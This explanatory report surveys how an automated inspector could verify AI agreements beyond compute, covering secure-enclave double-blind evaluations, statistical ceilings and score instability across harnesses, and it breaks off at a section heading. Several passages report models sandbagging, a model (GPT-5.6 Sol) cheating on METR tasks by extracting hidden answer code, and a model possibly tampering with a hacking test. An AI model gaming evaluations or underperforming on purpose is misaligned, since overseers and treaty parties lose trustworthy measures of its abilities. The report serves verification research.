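# What an automated inspector could verify about AI development besides computing power

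## What an inspector would have to check besides computing power

Verification lets each party to an agreement check whether the others keep the rules. In nuclear arms control, it relies largely on inspectors, seals and counts of physical things such as missiles and enriched uranium. People who design agreements on artificial intelligence have looked for something equally countable, and many have settled on computing power. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and a meter can count the operations they perform. But an agreement could also cap a test score or bar certain training data or lines of research, which such a meter can't detect. Checking compliance with those rules would require examining the developer's models, data, code and records. One option is an automated inspector, an AI system that examines this material and reports whether the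 developer kept the agreed rule.

Take two training runs, both invented for illustration. Each produces a language model with 100 billion parameters, or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), from 10 trillion tokens of text, a token being a word or a piece of one. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter per token, so each run takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

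Suppose two developers each train a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which takes about 87 days on 2,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The first trains on ordinary text. The second replaces one token in a thousand with laboratory protocols for making pathogens more transmissible, which the agreement forbids, and its model scores above the agreed ceiling on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. A chip counter would give the same reading for both. The reading would also be the same if the second developer broke a rule on methods, for instance by spending part of the same budget on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in a field where the agreement prohibits it.

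Developers also train models after the main run. This post-training shapes a model's behaviour and skills. Suppose the first developer, whose run was clean, later trains its finished model on one billion tokens of the forbidden protocols. That takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, a ten-thousandth of the original run, or about six and a half hours on 64 chips. Any limit on operations loose enough to allow ordinary research would also allow this.

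Once an agreement goes beyond chips, then, the inspector may face claims of several quite different kinds.

| Claim about | Example of a rule | What the inspector would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The model scores below a ceiling on a test of hacking skill | The model, the test, and the tools and limits around the model during the test |
| Training data | The training text contains no pathogen protocols | The data and the records of the run |
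| Model identity | The model in use is the one that passed inspection | The weights on the machines that serve users |
| Post-training changes | Nobody trains the model further in a restricted skill | Successive saved copies of the weights, and training logs |
| Safety procedures | The developer completes a risk review before release | Internal documents, records of decisions, staff |
| Research directions | Nobody pursues a forbidden line of research | Code, research plans, experiment logs |
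| Deployment and use | Only approved users reach the model's hacking skills | Access lists and usage logs |

Some of these checks have definite answers. Ordinary software, for example, can tell whether two files are identical, and does it better than an AI model would. Other checks require judgement. A draft agreement on superintelligence would require somebody to decide whether an experiment belongs to a forbidden line of research, and outside assessors embedded in AI companies judge whether safety reviews are adequate. The case for an automated inspector is strongest where a check requires judgement that a simple program can't provide and involves more material than people can read.

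### The four subgoals

A useful division of the problem comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not gone through formal peer review. It draws on the existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and it covers rules on models, data and code wherever the activity uses thousands of AI chips for several months. The starting point is a declaration, a developer's formal statement of what it trained, ran or did. The parties then have four things to establish:

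1. The developer did the declared work as claimed, so that the model and its outputs really came from the declared process.
2. The declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as a test score below the ceiling.
3. The declarations account for all the computing done in known data centres.
4. Nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could serve for a violation.

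An automated inspector that reads a dataset for pathogen protocols, or runs a test on a model, works on the second item. It can also help with other items, for example by looking for contradictions between a declaration and the logs. But the second developer could defeat even an inspector that never errs, because the inspector could give a correct answer about the wrong material. The developer could hand over a clean dataset and claim that the model was trained on it. It could also run the forbidden training in its known data centre and leave the run out of the declaration, or move the run to a building the other party doesn't know about.

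This is why Baker and colleagues regard much of the verification problem as the same whatever the rule. In their view, the hard part is identifying which models, data and code a developer used, and the desired tests come afterwards. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence. In the first, security features built into the chips could log traces of what the chips do. In the second, network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work. The third combines sensors such as power meters with physically secured chips that repeat parts of the declared work, to check that the results recur and the total adds up. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

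The paper outlines a plausible answer to every implementation problem it identified. This is encouraging, but the answers are still only designs, and many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheating state could get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. The personnel layers could start with little preparation, but how well they would work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyally or convincingly those accomplices lie. An automated inspector introduced soon would therefore depend mostly on human sources for assurance that it was looking at the right material.

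The paper also deliberately exempts activities below its threshold, such as the six-hour retraining on 64 chips. Inspectors could still detect the altered model if the developer then served it to millions of people, because that takes many chips, but not if only a few specialists used it.

Meeting all four subgoals would still leave a separate difficulty. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a party can confirm that a model scores below a ceiling and still not know whether the ceiling addresses the danger that led to the agreement. The people who write the rule have to settle that question, because an inspector cannot fix a badly chosen rule.

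### Fixed tests, human auditors and AI auditors

One of three broad ways to check that a declared model or dataset has the required property is for the parties to agree on a fixed test, either a set of questions with a scoring program or a scan of the data for listed passages. Both sides can read the code beforehand and repeat the result afterwards, and the output can be as small as a single number. But a fixed test finds only what its writers thought of, and a developer who knows what it contains can get around it by training the model on the answers or paraphrasing the listed passages.

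Human auditors can follow up an oddity, question staff and recognise a violation that nobody foresaw, but they are slow. At 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 250,000 years to read the 10 trillion tokens in the example. Sampling greatly reduces the work, provided that the auditor draws the sample and the developer has handed over everything. If one document in a thousand breaks the rule, a random sample of 5,000 documents has less than a 1% chance of missing every offending one. A harder problem is that auditors remember what they read, so a government that regards a model as a strategic asset will hesitate to let a rival's experts study its training code.

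An AI auditor could combine some of a person's judgement with a program's speed. A model with 10 billion parameters uses roughly two operations per parameter to read each token, so it could read the whole dataset with about a thirtieth of the operations used in the training run. In principle, the parties could also erase the auditor's memory afterwards.

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) develop that last idea in general form. They start from a classic cryptography puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. A trusted third party could look at both figures and announce the answer. Cryptographic protocols can replace the third party, but they become impractical when the question is loosely worded and the material is unstructured. For such cases, they propose using an AI model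 as the third party. Both sides agree on the model, the instructions, the permitted inputs and the permitted outputs, which for the millionaires are just the words "first" and "second".

Such an arrangement needs three properties. The model must be stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one use to the next. The system around it must control where information flows and let both sides verify that the agreed model and instructions are running. The model must also be trustworthy and capable of the task. Shumailov and colleagues describe an extreme version in which the parties X-ray a hardware copy of the model and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to wipe its memory.

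They judge all three properties only partly achievable at present. It is more practical to run the model in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose operator cannot read its contents and whose software others can confirm from outside. The enclaves on the AI chips they examined, Nvidia's H100 and H200, lacked mechanisms to keep data in memory confidential and to guarantee statelessness, so operators would have to isolate the machines and switch them off and on. The guarantees are also weaker than those of cryptography. This is partly unavoidable, because an instruction in ordinary language does not correspond to an exact mathematical function, so nobody can prove that the answers are right.

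Choosing the model is the hard part for an inspector. Two rival states would presumably insist on one whose weights both can examine. But the paper notes that an open model lets an adversary prepare misleading inputs offline, and in an inspection the suspected party supplies the inputs. That party could keep testing inputs on its own copy until the forbidden dataset passed. A secret model would be harder to fool this way, but both sides would be less likely to accept it. Models have become much more capable since the paper appeared in January 2025, which makes the "capable" half of the third requirement easier to meet. That progress does little to solve the hardware problem or this dilemma, and it remains quite uncertain when AI auditors would be ready.

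An inspector that may answer only "complied" or "breached" reveals at most one bit per inspection, which protects the developer's secrets. But it can't give reasons for its verdict, so a wrongly accused developer has nothing specific to rebut, and a suspicious government can't examine the reasoning.

### Access, completeness and error

What any of these auditors can find depends on how much access the developer gives them. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs, as a customer does. The auditor can run tests this way, but may not be able to tell whether a model lacks a skill or is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Intermediate arrangements add, for example, the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token, or permission to train the model a little further and see how fast the skill appears. White-box access lets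 the auditor examine the model's weights and internal activity. White-box access with full information adds what surrounds the model: training data, source code, internal records, usage logs, and people who can explain them. Any access that the public lacks counts as privileged access. Checking compliance with a rule about training data requires the fullest access, because a model can learn from a text without ever repeating it.

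More access for inspectors also means more material that a developer might alter before they arrive. The usual remedy is a commitment, in which the developer hands over a cryptographic fingerprint (or hash) of a file in advance. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and with a good function nobody has a practical way to produce a second file with the same string. When the inspector receives the file months later, it computes the hash again, and a match shows that the developer has not altered the file since the commitment. A match does not show that the developer committed to the right file, since the second developer could have committed to the clean dataset while training on the other one.

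A commitment also cannot show that no further file exists, so it cannot establish completeness, which means that the developer left nothing relevant out of what it showed the inspector. Visible gaps are easier to punish than gaps that nobody can see. Baker and colleagues note that the parties to an agreement could presume a violation when someone refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal itself as a breach.

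Completeness has a direct effect on how much an inspector's accuracy is worth. An inspector can err by a miss, when it fails to flag a violation, or by a false alarm, when it flags a permitted act. Write *m* for the share of violations that it misses among those present in its material, and *c* for the share of all violations that are present there at all. The share that it catches is then

*c* × (1 − *m*).

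If the material an inspector examines contains 70% of all violations (*c*) and the inspector misses 10% of those (*m*), it catches 63% of all violations. A perfect inspector would catch only 70%. Laboratory trials usually measure *m*, because the experimenters plant violations in the material they give the inspector. The checks on hidden data centres, unaccounted computing and false declarations determine *c*. *m* may also be higher in practice than in a trial, since a real cheat chooses the violations most likely to go undetected.

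False alarms become a burden when violations are rare. Suppose developers declare 1,000 training runs, ten of which break the rule. An inspector that misses one violation in ten and wrongly flags 5% of permitted runs will raise about 59 flags, of which nine are correct. If it wrongly flags only 1% of permitted runs, it will raise about 19 flags, and roughly half will still be wrong. A regulator overseeing companies might tolerate that, because people can look into each flag, but between rival governments every flag is a potential accusation, and investigating it means asking for still more access.

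### Where the diplomacy stands

The United States and China have so far agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which both governments announced after Donald Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026", according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A Chinese-language news report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as 27 November and said Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the first round.

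No report has been found that the November session took place. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject at the November APEC summit in Shenzhen.

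Verification does not appear in the published accounts of the agenda. Bessent said in a November speech, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and to warn each other of serious incidents. Sharing testing practices would be a modest start on the fixed tests that an agreement could use. In a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes going further and discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Experts interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the US broadcaster VOA, foresee a possible notification mechanism but no comprehensive governance of AI.

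The one substantive rule from the Shenzhen summit concerns military use, and it is far from something anyone could inspect. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes it both as human involvement in "any military decisions" and as human involvement in "major" military operations, which are very different rules. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments still have to settle which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

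The incident channel also needs shared definitions, though on a smaller scale. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, urged the two sides to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report, according to The Free Press Journal. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. Those reports would be limited declarations, and the other government would not yet have an agreed way to check them.

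## Re-running an agreed test on secret weights: the Gemini evaluation of August 2026

Secrecy complicates even what looks like the easiest rule to check, a ceiling on a test score. The developer won't hand over the model's weights because they are its most valuable property, and the tester won't hand over the questions because the developer could train the model on them. Under a ceiling on a dangerous skill, a developer would cheat by training the model to fail exactly those questions while leaving the skill intact, whereas the usual worry is an inflated score.

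In ordinary testing, either the evaluator reveals the test questions or the developer reveals the model's weights. An evaluator who sends questions through a company's public interface shows them to the company. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of research papers which found that 42% may have leaked test data to the models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way. The developer could instead give the evaluator a copy of the weights, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case in which a developer gave outsiders the readable weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to keep a test secret.

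In the summer of 2026, Google and several partners tried another option, which they announced on 27 August and describe in a technical report. They put the model and the questions into a secure enclave, so that the evaluators never saw the weights and Google never saw the questions.

### Who supplied what

Google supplied the cloud machine, the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the code that runs them. According to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, Google had presented the model in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest of its 2.5 family. The pilot therefore tested a small model that was already a year old.

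Two evaluators tested the model separately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, used questions from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. These came from a reserve set that no model had processed before, and covered subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that passes code and files between the parties and runs code only after both have approved it.

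In its run, AVERI used software to encrypt the questions and decrypt the answers, which its own staff then evaluated. MLCommons normally grades AILuminate with a group of AI models. Running such a grader inside the enclave could have let the parties release a single number without anyone reading the answers. Keeping the answers unread would matter more between rival governments, because a model's answers about weapons may themselves be dangerous.

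OpenMined reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google couldn't see the answers in either run. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for the work and afterwards gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. No safety score for the model was made public. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry (ISED) advises evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. Outsiders can judge the method from the technical report, but they learned nothing from the pilot about how safe Flash-Lite is.

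### Approving code that neither side can fully read

Chip makers designed enclaves to protect a customer from the company that owns the computer. They burn secret numbers into each chip during manufacture, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. They also publish certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, and the chip signs the resulting list of hashes, called the attestation. The customer sends data only if these hashes match those of the software it expects. The chip encrypts the enclave's working memory with a temporary key, which it destroys at shutdown.

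Trask and colleagues argue that the computer's owner and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat this, provided that the software inside has no flaw that lets data out.

Two parties who distrust each other can share an enclave if both check the hashes and both approve the code. In the puzzle of the two millionaires, approving the code is easy because it only compares two numbers. It is harder in a model evaluation because the code contains secrets. Google's inference code, which turns weights and a question into an answer, shows how the model works, and an evaluator's grading code may reveal what the test is meant to detect.

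The proposed solution relies on the fact that even secret code consists of small, ordinary steps. A language model's inference code can be written almost entirely as calls to public software libraries, for example to add two arrays of numbers, and an addition can't send anything over a network. Google can therefore black out the passages it wants to hide. A program called syft-restrict then checks that these passages call only operations on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way. A full run would go like this:

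1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
2. Each party asks the enclave for its signed hashes and checks them.
3. If necessary, each party uploads a fake model or fake test, so that the other can write code that fits the real one.
4. Each party uploads its real files and its code, with any redactions.
5. Each party reads what it can of the other's code, sees confirmation that the hidden passages keep to the list, and approves the run.
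6. The enclave executes the code and sends the result to whichever party, or both, they chose beforehand.

The list controls where data can go, but the evaluator can learn much less from it about what the hidden passages calculate. Hidden code could use only permitted arithmetic and still make the model's answers worse whenever a question concerned pathogens. The score would then understate the model's ability, even though no question had leaked. This matters little in a pilot meant to protect the questions, but a developer trying to stay below a ceiling would have a strong reason to try it.

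### Why Google still had to be trusted

Trask and colleagues describe several ways the pilot fell short of this design. Flash-Lite uses proprietary components, and rebuilding it from public operations alone would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's code would run without AVERI being able to inspect it or confine it to the list. AVERI also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hashes, because each build requires private signing keys, though the source code is open and outsiders have validated the build process. The evaluators also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation.

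People who rely on an enclave usually assume that the cloud provider has little reason to cheat the customer. In this pilot, Google was the cloud provider, but it also owned the model under test, had written the uninspected code and vouched for the enclave. The pilot still protected AVERI's questions much better than the public interface would have, since Google would have received them there in plain text. It would not satisfy a government that suspected the developer of cheating.

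Moving the enclave to a neutral cloud would remove part of the problem, but both parties would still have to trust the chip makers. The pilot used an Intel processor, which encrypted the main memory, and an Nvidia H100, one of the chips on which Shumailov and colleagues had found gaps in memory protection. Both companies are American, so a Chinese developer would have to entrust its weights to hardware designed in a rival country. Whoever runs the data centre also has physical access to the chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that attestation by trusted chips is unlikely to be enough on its own when a hostile state controls the data centre.

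Cryptography could remove the need to trust the chip's secrecy, but it is much slower. Rajore and colleagues ran Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a language test of 5,153 items. Each item took 0.053 seconds on an ordinary machine and 0.054 seconds in an enclave. Under a cryptographic protocol in which two machines compute on encrypted data, each item took 12.3 seconds, about 230 times as long as on the ordinary machine, and the machines had to exchange roughly 199,000 gigabytes. The protocol also required both sides to know the model's architecture, and this efficient version assumed that both would follow it.

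The pilot's model fitted on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas the largest models need many chips working together. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes an earlier prototype, listed the lack of support for several AI chips as a limit of confidential computing. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a post on the blog of the company that supplied the enclave, reports that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain has since run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight chips. Protection slowed ordinary use of the model by 6.7%. The slowdown rose to 33.4% when Pour Demain attached tools that copy out the model's internal activity, mainly because those tools make the processor send many more separate instructions over an encrypted link. Even that slowdown would be tolerable for an inspection. But models whose weights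 take up several terabytes were still too large for most practical systems in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

### The 2024 rehearsal and the cost of agreement

OpenMined had rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential questions, so nothing in the pilot was secret. Both organisations read and approved all the code, and the researcher could see the model's architecture. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestation.

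The rehearsal did measure the work of reaching agreement. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the joint process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds went on moving the files, running the test and returning the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports only that the run took "under two hours" once the files were in place, which is hard to reconcile with the shorter figure. The test put just five questions to GPT-2, so neither timing shows much about how long a serious inspection would take.

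Human work was again the main constraint in the 2026 evaluation, which used real secrets. Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia's measurements, put the extra computing at less than 5% and identify legal agreements and code review as the main cost. They don't say how many hours either took. Standard contracts and software that both sides have already examined should make a second inspection cheaper than the first, but every change to the developer's inference code would need a new review.

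Code review is also the step where an AI inspector could help most. In principle, a model inside the enclave could read the developer's unredacted code and report only whether the code sends data out or interferes with the answers. That would address the weakness of the list of permitted operations, which doesn't show what a calculation is for. The published accounts of the two pilots don't mention such a reviewer, and a developer could still write code to mislead one.

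### What a score from the enclave would prove

If AVERI had published a score, it would have shown only how these weights performed on this test in this harness. It would not have shown what the model could do with better tools or more effort, or whether it was sandbagging. It also would not have shown that Google's customers use the same weights, since a developer could substitute another model after the test. The enclave could make a later comparison possible by computing a hash of the weights and releasing it with the score. Trask and colleagues do not mention a published hash in their account of the pilot.

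Some tests would also make the enclave harder to secure. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) suggest in their announcement of the pilot, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that the method is particularly important for sensitive evaluations such as those of cybersecurity. A serious test of hacking skill gives the model tools and a network of practice machines, and a capable model might try to tamper with the test. Trask and colleagues speculate that the enclave would then stop at once, because its hash would no longer match. But by their description, the enclave hashes each layer of software as it loads, and an administrator who could log in afterwards might change the code without affecting the signed hash. Catching a model that did the same would require continued checks during the run.

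### How many questions a ceiling needs

Even an honest run leaves some doubt about the score. Take a ceiling of 20% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge and a model that answers 17% of the questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool, the score estimates how the model would do on the whole pool. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

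An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score will contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests. With 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.17 × 0.83/200), or about 2.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 12% to 22%, and the model could be well within the rule or in breach of it. With 2,000 questions, the interval shrinks to about 15% to 19%, which is narrow enough to determine whether the model complies.

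| Questions | Correct answers | 95% interval | Is the model below 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 34 | 11.8% to 22.2% | Unclear |
| 600 | 102 | 14.0% to 20.0% | Borderline |
| 2,000 | 340 | 15.4% to 18.6% | Yes |
| 24,000 | 4,080 | 16.5% to 17.5% | Yes |

Real tests span this range. MLCommons says the full AILuminate test has more than 24,000 prompts, although AVERI used only a selection. DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with a US government centre, has 600 questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A test of that size could only just show that a model scoring 17% was below the ceiling. If the model scored 19%, the parties would need about 5,900 questions to bring the top of the interval down to the ceiling. Running that many questions would be cheap, but writing them would be expensive because tests like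 DualChem depend on experts to select the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge to check them.

The agreement must also specify what happens when the interval includes the 20% ceiling. If the score alone decides, a model with a true rate of 22% will still pass a 200-question test slightly more than a quarter of the time. If the whole interval must instead fall below 20%, a model with a true rate of 17% will pass only about a quarter of the time, so an honest developer will face frequent accusations. With 2,000 questions, the 22% model passes on its score less than 2% of the time, and the 17% model meets the stricter standard about 94% of the time.

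Repeated attempts remove much of this protection. If passing depends only on the score and the developer may try three times, with 200 new questions each time, the 22% model has a better than 60% chance of passing at least once. Developers already select favourable results where the rules permit it. Trask and colleagues cite a leading company that tested 27 private variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published the top scorer. The agreement would therefore have to limit the number of attempts, and the inspector would need a record of all of them, including those the developer broke off.

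More questions don't correct a biased grader. If the grader marks 3% of wrong answers as right, a model with a true rate of 17% will appear to score about 19.5%. Questions that closely resemble one another also provide less information than the same number of independent questions, so the real interval is wider than the formula gives. The parties could avoid sampling error by defining the ceiling as a score on one fixed list of questions. The result would then be exact, apart from variation between runs, but it would be weaker evidence of the skill that the rule is meant to limit.

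### Testing another country's published models

This machinery is unnecessary when a developer publishes its weights. An evaluator can download them, run the test on its own machines and keep its questions private, without asking the developer for anything. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in September 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute did the same with Chinese open-weight models in July 2026. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the US partner in DualChem.

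When a model's weights are published, the developer can't hide code in the harness or see which questions the inspector asks. The inspector can also repeat the test as often as it likes, try different tools, or train the model further to see whether a skill emerges.

But others then have to trust that the owner of the test ran it correctly, as Rajore and colleagues point out. If a US agency announced that a Chinese model had exceeded a ceiling on secret questions, the developer couldn't rerun the test or challenge a bad question or a harsh grader. An enclave could help here too, by showing the developer that the score came from the agreed weights and code. Rajore and colleagues also propose letting an independent auditor check the quality of a private test.

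The larger weakness is that a test of published weights finds a breach too late to prevent the model's spread, because other people may already hold copies that nobody can recall. Such a test also doesn't assess any stronger model that the developer has kept to itself. To stop a dangerous model before its release, the parties would have to test it while its weights were still secret.

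## Whether a test score shows what a model can do: the three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

Asking more questions reduces the sampling error in a score, but testers still have to decide how to score answers that a model got by cheating. METR, a US non-profit that tests frontier models, faced this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR calculated three estimates of the model's skill from one set of runs. The highest was more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust.

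METR expresses skill at software work as a time horizon. It records how long people take to complete a set of tasks and then has the model attempt the same tasks. The 50% time horizon, as Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines it, is the human completion time of tasks that the model solves with 50% probability. To find it, METR fits a curve for the chance *p* that the model solves a task which takes a person a time *t*:

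*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ).

Here *h* is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. With β equal to 1, a model with a horizon of 10 hours would solve 80% of the tasks that take people 2.5 hours and 20% of those that take 40 hours.

The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but climbs fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Anyone who sets a ceiling in hours needs to know which part of the scale it falls on.

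### What to do with the runs in which the model cheated

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

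| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows why it matters how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Judged on these tasks alone, its horizon is below 16 hours, exactly 16 hours or above 16 hours, respectively.

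The higher readings are also beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for that reading extends to 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest reading is roughly level with that of the older Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

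Suppose an agreement had set a ceiling of 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would comply under METR's standard method and exceed the ceiling under the other two. Even the standard method wouldn't give a secure pass, since its interval reaches 40 hours. The parties would have to specify in the rule how to treat cheating. METR's standard method is sensible for its own purpose but suits a ceiling badly. It lowers the score of a model that cheats, so a developer close to the limit would have no reason to train the model not to cheat. And if the ceiling concerned hacking, a model that digs out hidden source code has arguably demonstrated the skill being limited.

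A better approach is to repair the task, run it again, and call the result unsettled until then. That takes time, and it may not end the dispute, because METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR did conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. But it based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend. An inspector who doesn't trust the developer can't rely on the developer's own scores in this way. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review was meant to catch confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

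METR has since updated its time horizon test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes such capabilities as also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. So an automated inspector can run tests, but on this evidence people still have to write them.

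Some critics think the scale overstates what models can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks which a program can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons in real work. If he is right, a model could cross a ceiling set in hours well before it posed the danger the ceiling was meant to guard against. The rule would then be stricter than intended, which is a less serious drawback than missing a breach.

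### One model, one day, two scores

Cheating is only one way a score can change while the model stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, published two sets of scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

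The sets differ in the harness. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's internal reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

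| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column. Under a ceiling of 80%, the model would have complied in one harness and been far over the limit in the other. In the Standard column, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, so an inspector can't assume that a higher reasoning setting always produces a higher score. A developer free to choose the setting could have reported 17.5%.

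OpenAI had already found the same effect with the earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed old material. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has a commercial interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own run with Astra supports this finding.

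People who know the field mix up the two kinds of figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. In a treaty dispute, each side would have a motive to confuse the two.

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

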